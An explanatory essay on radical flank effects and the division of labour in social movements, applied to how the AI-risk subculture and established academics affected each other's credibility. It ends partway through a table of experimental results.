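# Radical flanks and the division of labour between activists and scientists, applied to AI risk

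## What is a radical flank, and who are the two groups in the case of AI risk?

In the 2000s and early 2010s, two groups argued that advanced artificial intelligence could endanger all of humanity: a small, committed and somewhat odd subculture of bloggers, mailing-list regulars and self-taught theorists, and a handful of academics with university posts and reputations to lose. Together they may have made AI risk more believable than either group could have alone, with the subculture working out the arguments and the academics getting them a hearing. It is also possible that the subculture's strangeness made the academics seem strange too, and set the idea back by years. Both could be true, for different listeners.

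Sociologists have studied the general form of this question since the 1970s, mostly as the "radical flank effect". A movement's radical flank is the part whose demands, beliefs or tactics outsiders see as more extreme than the rest. The moderates are the members whom outsiders see as more reasonable. The effect is positive when the radicals' presence helps the moderates and negative when it harms them. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) treats the two as rival hypotheses about public support. Other researchers have counted donations, votes, laws or the fall of governments, and *The Radical Flank* (Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, 2024) attributes some of the disagreement in the field to these different measures. For AI risk, the gain that matters here is credibility, meaning how far a named audience treats a claim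 as worth taking seriously.

### Where the term comes from

The political scientist Jo Freeman introduced the phrase "radical flank" in 1975, when writing about the US women's liberation movement. Chenoweth and Schock (2015), in *Do Contemporaneous Armed Challenges Affect the Outcomes of Mass Nonviolent Campaigns?*, report that she applied it to groups, such as lesbian and socialist feminists, whose goals differed from those of most other organisations in the movement. Freeman thought these groups pushed the mainstream to do more than it would have chosen to do, and strengthened the bargaining position of reform bodies such as the National Organization for Women. Later writers mainly took up the claim about bargaining.

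The sociologist Herbert Haines named the radical flank effect and made it a research topic, first in a 1984 article on the funding of civil rights groups and then in a 1988 book, *Black Radicals and the Civil Rights Mainstream, 1954-1970*. In the book he argued that growing black radicalism helped the mainstream organisations succeed, contrary to a popular view that Black Power militants had hurt the whole civil rights movement by provoking a white backlash. His evidence was mostly records of the mainstream organisations' outside income, and those records had large gaps. *Radical Flank Effects*, his later encyclopaedia entry, describes a process involving radicals, moderates, and an outside party that forms a view of them. He allows that the same radicals may both help and harm the moderates.

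### Radical to whom, and in what respect

"Radical" has no fixed meaning. Haines ties the word to how much legitimacy the relevant outside audiences grant to a group's objectives, rhetoric and tactics, so the label can change with the audience or over time. In *An Imperfect Assessment of Movement Flank Actions*, a review of Haines's 1988 book, Morgan (1990) highlights the example of the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People, which was mainstream by the 1960s but had once been considered radical.

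A researcher's choices can also affect which group is labelled radical. Haines arranged seven organisations in a line, with the National Urban League at the moderate end and the Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee at the radical end. Morgan complained that Haines never explained how he had picked them. Much of Haines's argument about legislation relies on the Black Panthers and the Black Muslims, yet neither appears in the line. If he had added them, the Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee would no longer have been at the radical end.

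Many AI researchers would consider Eliezer Yudkowsky, the self-taught writer at the centre of the subculture, about as extreme as anyone in the argument. But Stop AI, a protest group of the 2020s, has criticised him and much of the rest of the AI safety world, according to Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*.

Groups also differ in what they are radical about. Chenoweth and Schock went through the literature and found scholars using the word in several ways:

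- Methods of action. Scholars usually rank nonviolent direct action (a blockade, say) as more radical than conventional politics, and violence as more radical again.
- Extent of change. Reform is more radical than the status quo, and revolution, or any other demand for everything at once, is more radical than reform.
- Rhetoric, ideology and willingness to compromise. Violent language, an exclusive ideology and a refusal to bargain all count towards the label.

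For most purposes, it is enough to distinguish a radical agenda, meaning extreme aims or claims, from radical tactics, meaning extreme methods such as blockades, damage or violence. Real radical flanks tend to have both, which is why, as Simpson and colleagues point out, earlier researchers had not tried to separate them. But a group can have one without the other. An example is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the oldest organisation of the AI subculture. In its communications strategy for 2024, MIRI said its objective was to convince the major powers to shut down the development of frontier AI (the most capable systems) worldwide. That agenda is very radical, but the method, persuading governments, is highly conventional.

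### Changing how others look, and doing different jobs

A flank effect occurs when one group changes how an audience judges another. A division of labour is when different groups do different tasks for one cause, whether or not anyone planned it. Either can happen without the other, but they are easy to confuse because the same two groups can show both.

The clearest examples of a flank effect without a division of labour come from experiments. In one, Dasch and colleagues had British participants read a made-up newspaper article about two groups protesting against a university's cut in sustainable catering. Both groups were fictional, so they could not have divided any work between them. Every version of the article described the larger, peaceful group in the same words. In one version the smaller group was also peaceful, and in another its members harassed people and a security guard got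 hurt. Participants supported the larger group more when it appeared beside the violent one.

Moderates and radicals do not need to be on good terms for their movement to benefit. McCammon, Bergner and Arch (2015), in *Are You One of Those Women?*, studied the campaign for an Equal Legal Rights Amendment in Texas from the late 1950s to the early 1970s, and concluded that conflict inside the women's movement could help it. The moderates could publicly distance themselves from the radicals, which is usually called dissociation, and then take their case to the political elite. The two groups did not have to coordinate to do this.

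A division of labour can exist without a flank effect. Suppose a blogger works out an argument, a philosopher tightens it and publishes it with a university press, and a civil servant reads only the book. The blogger has helped the cause, but the civil servant has never heard of the blogger, and so cannot find the philosopher moderate by comparison or guilty by association. A flank effect needs an audience that knows about both groups, whereas a division of labour can work when the audience knows about only one, and may sometimes work better that way.

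One opinion essay, *the failed strategy of artificial intelligence doomers*, attributes the intellectual authority of the people most worried about extinction to sophisticated arguments and endorsements from recognised scientific and intellectual elites. If the arguments came largely from the subculture and the endorsements largely from the academics, that would be a plausible division of labour. Its plausibility should not count for too much, though, because Olzak and Ryo's *Organizational Diversity, Vitality and Outcomes in the Civil Rights Movement* notes that sociologists often assert that a variety of organisations helps a movement but rarely test it.

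### The claim and the people who made it

The AI risk claim is roughly that people may build an AI system much more capable than themselves, and that this system might pursue goals its makers did not intend and could no longer correct. The result could be human extinction, which *AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021) identifies as the distinctive scenario of the AI safety field.

Even "the claim" can take a radical or a moderate form. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) summarises a 2021 essay in which Alex Flint tried to argue that precaution is prudent using very few assumptions: highly capable AI is likely this century, rapid shifts in power have historically been dangerous, and companies deploy AI for profit and without coordination. A reader could accept this whole argument and still find the subculture's full position wild.

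The subculture formed around the Singularity Institute (later MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000. Its members met on the mailing lists of transhumanists, who want people to use technology to overcome their biological limits, and then on two blogs, *Overcoming Bias* and *LessWrong*. *LessWrong* became the main forum of the "rationalists", who try to improve their own reasoning and take unusual conclusions seriously when the reasoning seems to lead there. Some outsiders noticed mainly the unusual conclusions. *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (2024) mentions earlier scholarship that connected the forum with "implicitly religious" thought experiments such as Roko's Basilisk, in which a future AI punishes people who knew it might exist and did not help create it. This picture of the forum is lopsided, but it matters here because how outsiders see a group determines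 whether it is a radical flank.

The academics here are people with standing in universities or established research who argued publicly that advanced AI could be dangerous. They include Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook, and Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher who directed the Future of Humanity Institute. The group's research centres included the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge and, from 2016, the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley.

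Bostrom was also a broker, meaning a person or body that belongs to two groups and carries ideas, people or money between them. He had been active in transhumanist circles before he had an institute at Oxford. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, gave money to the Singularity Institute and helped found the Cambridge centre. The Future of Life Institute, which Tallinn founded with the physicist Max Tegmark and others, brought the two groups together at a conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015. Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, calls the conference a landmark and connects it with an open letter that drew more than 8,000 signatures.

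Other movements also have brokers. *Waves of Contention*, a comparison of the US civil rights, animal rights and AIDS movements, assigns the bridging role to the moderates, who stand between a radical flank and a conservative one with links to state officials. In AI, fairly few people seem to have filled this role, and some of them could reasonably be placed in either group.

Later academic writing shows how blurred the line became. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces AI safety to "philosophers like Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky", giving both men the same profession, and *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) names the same pair as the field's intellectual roots. *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (2021), however, names Russell and Bostrom when it mentions the field's high-profile endorsements. A few background paragraphs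 are thin evidence, but they fit a pattern in which scholars credit Yudkowsky with ideas and cite other people to show the field's standing.

### Extreme claims, quiet methods

The early subculture was radical in its claims and aims. Yudkowsky and those closest to him thought that machines far smarter than people were coming, that such machines would probably be lethal by default, and that a small group might have to work out how to build a safe one. They worked lawfully and quietly, through essays, workshops, fundraising and private conversation. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* says the wider AI safety movement has worked mostly behind the scenes, in an "inside game". Even ordinary lobbying seems to have come late. In *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), an interview study, people in the field listed a history of ignoring policy as a route to safety among the movement's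 mistakes, though the sample was not representative and nobody from MIRI was available to take part. Street protest on any scale came only after 2023.

This makes AI risk an awkward fit for the research on flanks, most of which concerns tactics. Chenoweth and Schock restrict themselves to armed groups. Dasch and colleagues define the radical flank in their experiments by its methods and keep its demands the same as the moderates'. Simpson and colleagues varied agenda and tactics separately, and attribute the gain in support for moderates to the tactics. If that result applied to AI risk, a law-abiding subculture with extreme beliefs should have had little effect on the academics' standing. But it may well not apply, because the participants were judging animal rights and climate groups, whose causes most people already know. Someone hearing for the first time that AI could cause human extinction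 has no such background, and may rely much more on who is saying it and who else believes it.

### Four audiences

Credibility depends on the audience. Jasper and Duyvendak have edited a catalogue of the players that protesters deal with, including scientists, the mass media, religious organisations, recruits and funders. For AI risk, it is enough to distinguish four audiences.

- **AI researchers** can examine the technical parts of the argument themselves, and they care about a speaker's record in the field. *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* described AI safety in 2021 as a nascent community without an independent conference, still debating when and whether its concerns would come true. Workshops on the subject had by then become a regular fixture at the big AI conferences.
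- **Funders** do not need a field to agree. One convinced donor can keep a small institute alive for years. The same 2021 paper reports interest from philanthropic organisations and industry leaders, at a time when researchers were still arguing about the premise.
- **Officials** need advice they can use. Belfield borrows a list of conditions under which expert communities persuade them: the issue is uncertain and salient, the experts have access, respected numbers exist and the proposals suit existing institutions, the policy process is at an early or technical stage, and the experts look credible and more united than their rivals. An argument could be sound and fail most of these.
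- **The public** mostly hears about all this second-hand, and is hardly a single audience. In their American experiment, on protests against fracking, Dasch and colleagues found that people who already sympathised with the cause reacted more strongly to the protesters' choice of tactics.

Effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to wherever they do the most good, treats preventing extinction as a moral priority, so the field's ties to it probably helped with donors who shared that outlook. But several scholars have criticised those ties and the field's links to rationalism. *Studying People to Study AI* cites Ahmed and colleagues (2023) and Gebru and Torres (2024) for the argument that these connections fostered ideological sameness and shut out people who were not already insiders.

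Officials can also differ among themselves, depending on how much freedom the rules leave them. *The Radical Flank Revisited*, a study of opposition to US hydroelectric facilities between 1987 and 2019, found that the radical flank effect was stronger and the businesses did worse where regulators had wide discretion. The effect reversed where they had little, and the businesses benefited.

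## How could radicals help or harm moderates, and how could activists and scientists help each other?

Writers on the subject describe at least four ways radicals can affect moderates, which makes the reversal in the hydroelectric study less surprising. Radicals can make moderates look mild by comparison, or make them look just as extreme. They can put so much pressure on a target that it turns to the moderates for a deal. They can also get people discussing ideas that were previously too strange to raise. For AI risk, it matters a lot which of these effects require threats or disruption, because the early subculture had little except its claims.

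### Contrast and assimilation

Contrast occurs when someone hears about two groups in the same movement, takes the more extreme one as a reference point, and finds the other more reasonable than they would have found it alone. The moderates don't need to change their message, and nobody needs to feel threatened. If contrast is at work, people who know about the radicals should rate the moderates as less extreme than people who don't, even when everyone has read the same statement from the moderates. The experiment about university catering had roughly this design.

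Activists often assume that they benefit from the contrast with more radical groups. In *Harnessing Purity and Pragmatism*, Conner and Epstein (2007) report that Ingrid Newkirk, the founder of People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals, holds this view. Her organisation has thrown red paint on fashion-show runways, but she thinks it seems less threatening because the Animal Liberation Front raids fur farms.

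In assimilation, or guilt by association, the onlooker also hears about both groups, but treats them as one and applies what they know about the radicals to the moderates. Signs of this would include journalists using one label for both groups, moderates having to answer for things they never said, and ratings of the moderates moving towards those of the radicals. *The Radical Flank Revisited* cites two British examples. Munro (2005) found that the media portrayed moderate and radical animal rights campaigners in the same negative way, and Wall (1999) found that the environmental group Earth First! suffered a loss of reputation when more radical animal liberation activists joined its efforts.

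Whether onlookers contrast moderates with radicals or see them as alike may depend on how they sort people into categories. In 1992, the psychologists Norbert Schwarz and Herbert Bless reported a study in which they had some German students think about a politician from a notorious scandal. Those students then trusted politicians in general less, but trusted other named politicians more. Schwarz and Bless argued that the disgraced man lowered the students' opinion of politicians as a category because he belonged to it, but served only as a comparison when they judged another individual. If the same holds for movements, a notorious rationalist could lower someone's opinion of "AI doomers" but raise their opinion of Stuart Russell.

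Neither contrast nor assimilation requires radical tactics. A strange enough claim could produce either, provided the audience has heard it and knows who made it. Thomas Lyon's collection *Good Cop/Bad Cop* (2010) has a corporate example of contrast that involved no blockades. ExxonMobil's rejection of climate science made BP look moderate when BP acknowledged in 1997 that human-caused climate change was a problem.

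### Widening what people can discuss

Some radicals have deliberately taken extreme positions to make moderates look reasonable. Carnegie Council's *No Compromise in Defense of the Earth* quotes Howie Wolke, a founding member of Earth First!, who meant the group to be the "sacrificial lamb of the environmental movement". It would make the Sierra Club, a large and respectable conservation organisation, look moderate "by taking positions that most people would consider ridiculous". Radical environmentalists of the time held views extreme enough for this purpose, such as wanting an immediate and drastic fall in the human population and a zero-growth economy.

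Wolke's plan relied partly on contrast, but he also hoped that the ridiculous positions would change what the public thought about nature, which is a different process. Radicals state a position outside the range that respectable people will discuss. As they repeat it, the position becomes familiar, opponents start arguing with it instead of ignoring it, and people can then hold a weaker version without embarrassment. Political commentators often call the range of acceptable positions the "Overton window", after the American policy analyst Joseph Overton.

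Contrast changes how people judge a group, while widening changes how they judge a claim, so widening can affect someone who doesn't know who first made the claim, and its effect can outlast the people who made it. If widening succeeds, it should also weaken contrast over time, because the radicals' own position starts to look less extreme and no longer does much to make others look moderate.

Radical claims can be enough to widen the range of views people take seriously, though somebody has to hear them, and disruptive tactics are one way to get attention. The Occupy Wall Street movement, which camped in public squares after the 2008 financial crisis, combined the two. *The Radical Flank Revisited* cites Rowe and Carroll (2014) as finding that Occupy's radical anarchist positions made it easier for more moderate socialists to put income inequality on the political agenda. It is hard to tell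 how much of that came from the positions and how much from the camps. It is also easy to claim in hindsight that radicals widened debate, because nearly every accepted idea had some early, unpopular supporters. Better evidence would be a claim appearing in mainstream venues where radicals had recently pushed it, but not in others.

### Bargaining

A target can give moderates what they want without thinking any better of them. Suppose a boycott by radicals would cost a company $10 million, while a deal with a moderate group would cost $3 million and probably end the boycott. The company has a reason to sign even if it thinks the moderates' demands are silly. In Resources' *The Environmental Movement*, Lyon calls the two kinds of environmental group "bad cops" and "good cops". Bad cops threaten to harm a business unless it changes, and good cops offer technical help and public endorsement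 if it does.

If this explanation is right, concessions should follow threats, grow with the size of the threat, and go mainly to the moderates. The third prediction distinguishes bargaining from ordinary coercion. *The Radical Flank Revisited* explains that radicals usually ask for more than the target can offer, and their disruptiveness makes them poor negotiating partners. Moderates are easy to deal with, and therefore easy to delay. The paper cites a study of oil and gas companies in which protests combined with congressional hearings made the companies less likely to concede to radicals and more likely to respond to moderates.

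The standard example of radicals helping moderates involves the office-supply chain Staples. According to *The Radical Flank Revisited*, the Rainforest Action Network used protests and a consumer boycott against Staples because it bought from companies that caused deforestation in Indonesia. Staples then chose to cooperate with the Environmental Defense Fund, a more moderate group that it was willing to negotiate with.

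Accounts from the time only partly fit this story. Grist reported protests by the Rainforest Action Network and others at Staples stores, where the company was already putting up signs about recycled content and preparing employees for questions, which is consistent with it. But when Staples announced a new paper policy in November 2002, the campaigners' press release, *Activists Convince Staples to go Old-Growth Free* (Hammersley, 2002), described the company as meeting the demands of the protest coalition itself after more than 600 protests. The release lists over twenty member organisations, including the Rainforest Action Network and groups of Earth First!, and does not mention the Environmental Defense Fund. The coalition was mostly concerned with forests in Canada and the United States, so the Indonesian story may belong to another campaign. Even so, Staples was evidently able to deal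 with people who had picketed its shops, since *Staples helps preserve Appalachian forests* (The Recycler, 2017) reports that it later became partners with the Dogwood Alliance, whose founder had helped to coordinate those protests.

Staples also had no wish to credit the protesters, and its announcement attributed the policy to its "solid history of dedication to the environment" (Staples, 2002). Most targets would presumably do the same, so it is hard to confirm bargaining from a target's stated motives.

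Activists may not leave a company alone for long after it makes a concession. Lyon notes that a campaign group that promises to leave a reformed company alone has an incentive to keep its promise only if the reforms have made some other company a better target. Rainforest Action Network's *STAPLES* describes how activists went back into a store with a banner when Staples decided to resume buying from Asia Pulp and Paper, an Indonesian supplier.

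Bargaining needs a threat, which usually comes from radical tactics. A radical agenda is enough of a threat by itself only if the people who hold it might win. For example, employers and governments accepted trade unions partly to head off workers who wanted to control production themselves. The threat can also be to a reputation. *The Radical Flank Revisited* argues that public attacks on a regulator's competence create a crisis of legitimacy, which the regulator can resolve by conceding to moderates. A regulator with little discretion has less reason to concede, because it can blame the legislators who wrote the rules. The early AI subculture threatened nobody's revenue and hardly anybody's reputation, so bargaining probably explains very little of what happened before 2023.

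### Gupta's game

In a 2002 paper on regional nationalist movements, the political scientist Devashree Gupta modelled these choices as a simple game. The moderates first decide whether to dissociate themselves from the radicals. The target, typically a government, then decides whether to concede. If it refuses, the result depends on whether it is strong enough to suppress the movement.

| Moderates | Target | Target's strength | Result | Moderates | Radicals |
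|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dissociate | Concedes | Either | Concessions to the moderates only: positive flank effect | Gain | Lose |
| Dissociate | Refuses | Strong | Target represses the whole movement | Lose | Lose |
| Dissociate | Refuses | Weak | Movement radicalises: negative flank effect | Lose | Gain |
| Stay together | Concedes | Either | Concessions to the whole movement | Gain | Gain |
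| Stay together | Refuses | Strong | Target represses the whole movement | Lose | Lose |
| Stay together | Refuses | Weak | The whole movement wins | Gain | Gain |

Dissociating from the radicals looks like a poor choice for moderates if it doesn't change what the target does. If the target concedes, the moderates gain either way, and if a strong target refuses, they lose either way. If a weak target refuses, they win only if they stand with the radicals. So dissociation is worthwhile only if it makes the target more likely to concede. It plausibly does, since satisfying the moderates should take smaller concessions than satisfying everyone, but this is an assumption about the target that the moderates have to get right.

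A weak target has good reason to concede to moderates who have separated themselves from radicals, because refusing would leave the radicals in control of the movement. A strong target can refuse everyone, and has to weigh the downsides of repression against what it would give up by conceding to the moderates. Separating from radicals is therefore most useful against strong targets, because it reduces what they would have to give up. Against a weak target, the moderates would probably have won concessions without it.

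Gupta also defines a negative flank effect more narrowly than usual. She uses the term only for cases where the radicals gain at the moderates' expense. If an audience lumps the two together and dismisses both, most writers would call that a negative flank effect too, but Gupta counts it as a weakening of the whole movement.

Gupta's game has to be stretched somewhat to cover credibility. AI researchers in the 2000s had nothing to repress and could ignore the subject without losing anything, which made them a strong target in her terms. Her game would then predict a loss for the whole movement unless someone found a version of the claim that researchers could accept without giving up much.

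### A firm facing two activists

The radicals in Gupta's game make no choices, but *Extending Nonmarket Strategy* (Baron, Neale and Rao, 2016) includes them as players. Its formal model has a confrontational activist, who can launch a campaign against a firm, and a cooperative activist, who can work with it. The firm decides what to offer the cooperative activist in the hope of avoiding the campaign. There are two types of firm, one that only maximises profit and one that already regulates itself to some degree.

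The players' behaviour depends on a few psychological factors: whether activists favour the self-regulating firm, whether they know that the confrontational activist's threat benefits the cooperative one (a positive externality), and whether each activist cares only about its own accomplishments or about what the two accomplish together. Baron and colleagues ran an online experiment to measure how strong these factors are and calibrated the model with the results.

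The firm offered the cooperative activist more when the confrontational one could do greater harm, which is the central prediction of the bargaining account. The activists favoured the self-regulating firm. The confrontational activist threatened it with a less aggressive campaign, and it was able to make lower offers than the profit-maximising firm. Donors also recognised that the leverage came from the confrontational activist, and exploited it by moving money there from the cooperative one. They moved more money when the activists cared about their joint accomplishments.

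This is cleaner evidence than the Staples story, because the threat varied and the offers varied with it. But the players were participants in an online study, with no shops to defend or members to satisfy. Baron and colleagues also used the experiment to fill in the model, so it isn't an independent test of the model.

The result about donors suggests that even a positive flank effect could hurt the moderates in some way. There is a hint of this outside the laboratory, in research that Conner and Epstein describe by Nicholas Switanek, then a doctoral student at Stanford. He classified more than 12,000 American environmental non-profits by whether they worked with companies, and found that between 1999 and 2006 those that did failed more often than those that didn't. Switanek's explanation, though, was that people like the identity that comes from belonging to something that stands against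 the mainstream, and a group that works with business gives them less of it.

### Different jobs for one cause

In everything described so far, radicals help by being noticed or feared. A division of labour requires them to do useful work themselves. Environmental groups seem to have divided their work this way without much planning. In *Shades of Green*, published in Stanford Social Innovation Review, Andrew Hoffman mapped the business ties of 69 large American groups. Twenty-five, including Greenpeace, had no ties to companies. Hoffman thinks these "isolates" state the movement's aims most strongly but must usually rely on others to put them into practice. "Mediators", such as the Environmental Defense Fund, have ties across many industries and great credibility with companies, but run some risk that the companies will co-opt them.

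Olzak and Ryo tested whether this sort of variety helps, using data on 292 national black organisations in the United States. Between them, the organisations described 23 different goals and 51 different activities. For each year, Olzak and Ryo calculated the chance that two randomly chosen organisations would differ, which is one minus the sum of the squared shares of each category. If half the organisations litigated and half marched, the score would be 0.5. More variety in goals went with more protest, and more variety in tactics made the movement more likely to get the policies it wanted.

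That is encouraging for the idea of a division of labour, but a movement with varied tactics also has a radical flank, so the policy gains could have come from bargaining or contrast. The data also left out research centres, so we need studies of how ideas spread through science and government to see what scientists might add.

### Getting a hearing from scientists

In *A General Theory of Scientific/Intellectual Movements* (2005), the sociologists Scott Frickel and Neil Gross examined collective efforts to pursue a research programme despite resistance from other scholars. They proposed that such a movement is more likely to emerge when high-status people in the field have complaints about its main direction. They also proposed that it is more likely to succeed when it has access to jobs, money and prestige, when members have places to meet recruits, and when they present its ideas in terms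 that matter to others in the field.

The emphasis on status conflicts with the romantic picture of young outsiders overthrowing the old guard. A graduate student who still needs a job may have the same complaint as a famous professor, but the professor has a secure post and can supervise students, help them find jobs, and expect colleagues to at least read a paper about it. If Frickel and Gross are right, an unusual idea should circulate for years with little effect on a field, and then gain papers, students and funding after prominent people take it up. But prominent people may also join when they can see that an idea is about to take off, in which case the same sequence would appear even if their status had made no difference.

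The claim has to be contentious enough to meet resistance, but the process involves no radical tactics, and the theory gives no special role to people more extreme than the scholars. A committed fringe could still contribute an early version of the argument, a place to meet, and recruits who already care.

### Persuading people without getting the credit

An outsider group may also change minds directly while appearing to fail. In a classic experiment published in 1969, the psychologist Serge Moscovici and two colleagues showed groups of six people blue slides and asked them to name the colour aloud. Two members of each group were secretly working for the experimenters. When those two called every slide green, the others said "green" about 8% of the time, while people in groups without them almost never did. When the two said "green" on only two-thirds of the slides, the effect nearly vanished.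 In a later private test, many participants who had heard the consistent minority had shifted the point at which they called a blue-green colour green, including people who had never agreed with the minority aloud.

Moscovici later argued that majorities mostly get people to comply in public, while a consistent minority makes them think about the issue and can convert them in private. People who change their minds this way may not want to be associated with the minority, or may forget where the idea came from, which other psychologists have called "social cryptomnesia". A 1994 review of the experiments by Wendy Wood and colleagues found that minorities did influence private and indirect measures more than public agreement. However, the effects are often small, and judging the colour of a slide is very different from deciding whether to worry about human extinction.

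Minority influence works with claims alone, but how the minority makes them matters. Gabriel Mugny found that a consistent minority that is willing to bargain tends to do better than one that looks rigid. Work by Stamos Papastamou suggests that a minority also loses influence when listeners attribute its opinion to its members' psychology, which would be a problem for a group that outsiders already find odd. Minority influence also leads people to forget or hide who persuaded them, so if they don't credit the subculture, that would fit both minority influence and no influence. Private letters, drafts or interviews would be better evidence of its influence than citations.

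### Keeping a cause alive

Somebody also has to keep working on a cause when few others are interested. Verta Taylor studied this in *Social Movement Continuity* (1989), which follows the US women's rights movement from 1945 to the 1960s. A small group around the National Woman's Party kept campaigning for an Equal Rights Amendment through two decades of hostility or indifference, while most of the public thought the movement had died after women won the vote in 1920. Taylor called this holding pattern "abeyance".

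The group survived because its members were unusually committed and stayed for a very long time, and because it was centralised, exclusive and had a rich culture of its own. When mass feminism returned in the 1960s, its members could pass on contacts, a ready-made demand and a sense of continuity with the suffragists. This inheritance is the evidence for abeyance, because the holdouts would have made little difference if the new wave had found its own people and demands.

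An abeyance group does not need radical tactics, and can seldom carry them out when support is low. Its demand only has to be far enough from current opinion that others have given up on it. But the exclusiveness and intense shared culture that hold such a group together can make it look like a sect, which could encourage assimilation once a wider audience appears. The National Woman's Party had this problem, as its members were ageing, mostly white and well-off, and did not recruit well.

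### Advising governments

Peter Haas's work on "epistemic communities" is about the opposite end of the process, where experts already have standing and governments want their advice. In the standard account, a 1992 article in *International Organization*, Haas defines an epistemic community as a network of recognised experts who share values, beliefs about what causes a problem, standards for judging evidence, and a policy they want adopted.

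Officials facing a technical problem often don't know what their country's interests are. They ask experts, and if the experts agree, their account of the problem shapes the options that officials consider. Some of the experts then take jobs in ministries and international bodies, where they can keep the policy going after attention fades. Haas's best-known case is the agreement to clean up the Mediterranean. He argued that countries adopted stronger pollution controls where marine scientists and ecologists had gained positions in government. If this mechanism is at work, policy should follow the experts' shared view even where officials had wanted something else, and policy should be weaker where the experts are divided or shut out.

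The experts' influence depends on officials seeing them as advisers, so radical tactics by the experts would probably do harm. Experts can make radical claims, but doing so is awkward because their authority rests on agreement among people with recognised competence. Campaigners can help by making an issue urgent enough that officials seek advice. They don't need to belong to the experts' network to do this, and it may be easier for the experts if they stay outside it.

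### When is a positive effect more likely?

Several conditions come up repeatedly in discussions of radical flanks. Most are reasonable inferences from cases and models, and researchers have tested few of them directly.

Visible separation between moderates and radicals is probably the most common condition for radicals to help moderates. An audience that can easily tell the groups apart has less reason to lump them together, and a target that wants a deal knows which group to approach. Open conflict can create that separation, as in the Texas campaign described in *Are You One of Those Women?*. Separation matters less for widening the range of acceptable views, because a claim can spread without anyone knowing which group it came from. The people involved disagree about whether AI groups should dissociate from one another.

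Low polarisation should help too. In a polarised argument, organised opponents have every reason to link moderates to their most embarrassing allies. AI risk in the 2000s had plenty of sceptics but no organised opposition, so this condition probably favoured the academics at the time.

A third condition is existing momentum. If some change is likely anyway, a government loses little by granting modest reforms early to calm the radicals. Belinda Robnett and Rebecca Trammell argued in a 2004 conference paper that radicals are more useful near the peak of a movement, before it has won its concessions, and may damage the moderates' image once it is in decline. But moderates in a movement that is already winning would often have gained without any radicals, so it is easy to credit radicals with gains they didn't cause. AI risk had almost no momentum in the 2000s, so this confusion doesn't affect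 its early history.

The radicals' strength may also matter. *Strength in Weakness*, a conference paper whose examples run from Hamas to New York Radical Women, argues that weak flanks are better at making a movement's centre look moderate and at playing the bad cop, while strong ones tend to provoke a backlash and damage the whole movement's credibility. A small institute and a couple of blogs would count as a weak flank by almost any standard, but a flank can also be so weak that the audience never hears of it.

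## What do experiments, surveys and funding records show?

Researchers have looked for radical flank effects in financial records, online experiments, opinion polls and records of uprisings. When one group in a movement turns to violence or destruction, support for a peaceful group in the same movement sometimes rises a little and seldom falls. Extreme aims without extreme methods seem to have less effect, though the evidence for this comes mainly from one pair of experiments.

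### The civil rights movement's money

Haines's income records run from 1952 to 1970 and cover money from individuals, churches, unions, foundations, companies and the government. According to Morgan, the moderate organisations' outside income generally rose from 1957, and the whole movement's income rose dramatically in the 1960s. The Congress of Racial Equality and the Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee, the two most radical of Haines's seven groups, generally received less after 1965. If white donors had blamed the whole movement for its militants, the moderates should have lost income too.

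However, 46% of the income data was either missing or estimated by Haines. The rise lasted more than a decade, so it could be real even if many of the estimates were wrong. Its timing is less certain, though, and Haines's claim that the radicals helped cause the rise depends on that timing.

Any of several other events in those years could have brought in money for the moderates without help from the radical organisations Haines studied. In 1962 the Kennedy administration encouraged foundations to pay for voter registration in the South, and the money went through the Southern Regional Council, one of the seven organisations he studied. Congress passed the Civil Rights Act in 1964 and the Voting Rights Act in 1965. Riots broke out in Los Angeles in 1965, and in Newark and Detroit in 1967. The Ford Foundation made civil rights a priority after McGeorge Bundy became its president in 1966. A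 donor who gave because of the riots was arguably responding to a radical flank, but the rioters were not among the organisations whose accounts Haines had.

His evidence on legislation looks weaker still. He credited the radical flank with four major laws of 1964 and 1965, because they met old demands of the moderate organisations at a time when many black Americans seemed to be giving up on gradual methods. But the Black Panther Party, one of the groups he relied on here, did not exist until October 1966, after all four laws had passed.

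Voters may also have reacted differently from donors. Dasch and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Omar Wasow, which found that violent black-led protests in the 1960s shifted public discussion from civil rights to "social control" and moved some white voters towards the Republicans. The findings on donors and voters could both be correct, since foundations choosing between grant applications are a different audience from voters watching riots on television.

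### Separating tactics from agenda

Funding records can't show what would have happened without the radicals, so Simpson and colleagues ran two online experiments with invented movements. In each, participants read about one group, answered questions about it, and then read about a second, moderate group, which was described the same way to everyone. The first group came in four versions, with either a moderate or a radical agenda and either moderate or radical tactics. The researchers could then check whether moderates gain from another group's radical agenda or from its radical tactics.

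Experiment 1 was about animal rights and had 1,116 American participants, with an equal mix of Republicans, Democrats and independents. It varied the agenda and tactics of one activist group. In the moderate agenda, the group wanted better conditions on factory farms and less meat-eating; in the radical one, it wanted people to stop eating animals or using animal products. Its moderate tactics were marches and teach-ins. When its tactics were radical, they included blocking traffic and dousing streets and delivery trucks with blood and entrails, and some of its activists advocated violence against farmers. A second group, the moderate People Against Cruelty to Animals, held demonstrations with singing and speeches.

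Experiment 2, on climate change, had 1,656 participants. Simpson and colleagues preregistered it, publishing their hypotheses and planned analyses in advance. The first group wanted either to phase out fossil fuels in cars and heating over 15 years or to end all fossil fuel use within one year. Its activists either marched peacefully or damaged fossil fuel companies' property and threw stones and bottles at employees' cars. The moderates lobbied, organised petitions and taught people about the scientific consensus.

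The table gives participants' average ratings of the moderates, on a seven-point scale in experiment 1 and a 100-point scale in experiment 2. "Identification" is how similar participants felt to the moderates.

| Version of the other group | Identification, exp. 1 | Support, exp. 1 | Identification, exp. 2 | Support, exp. 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate agenda, moderate tactics | 3.89 | 4.90 | 52.55 | 68.44 |
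| Moderate agenda, radical tactics | 4.36 | 5.32 | 58.19 | 73.52 |
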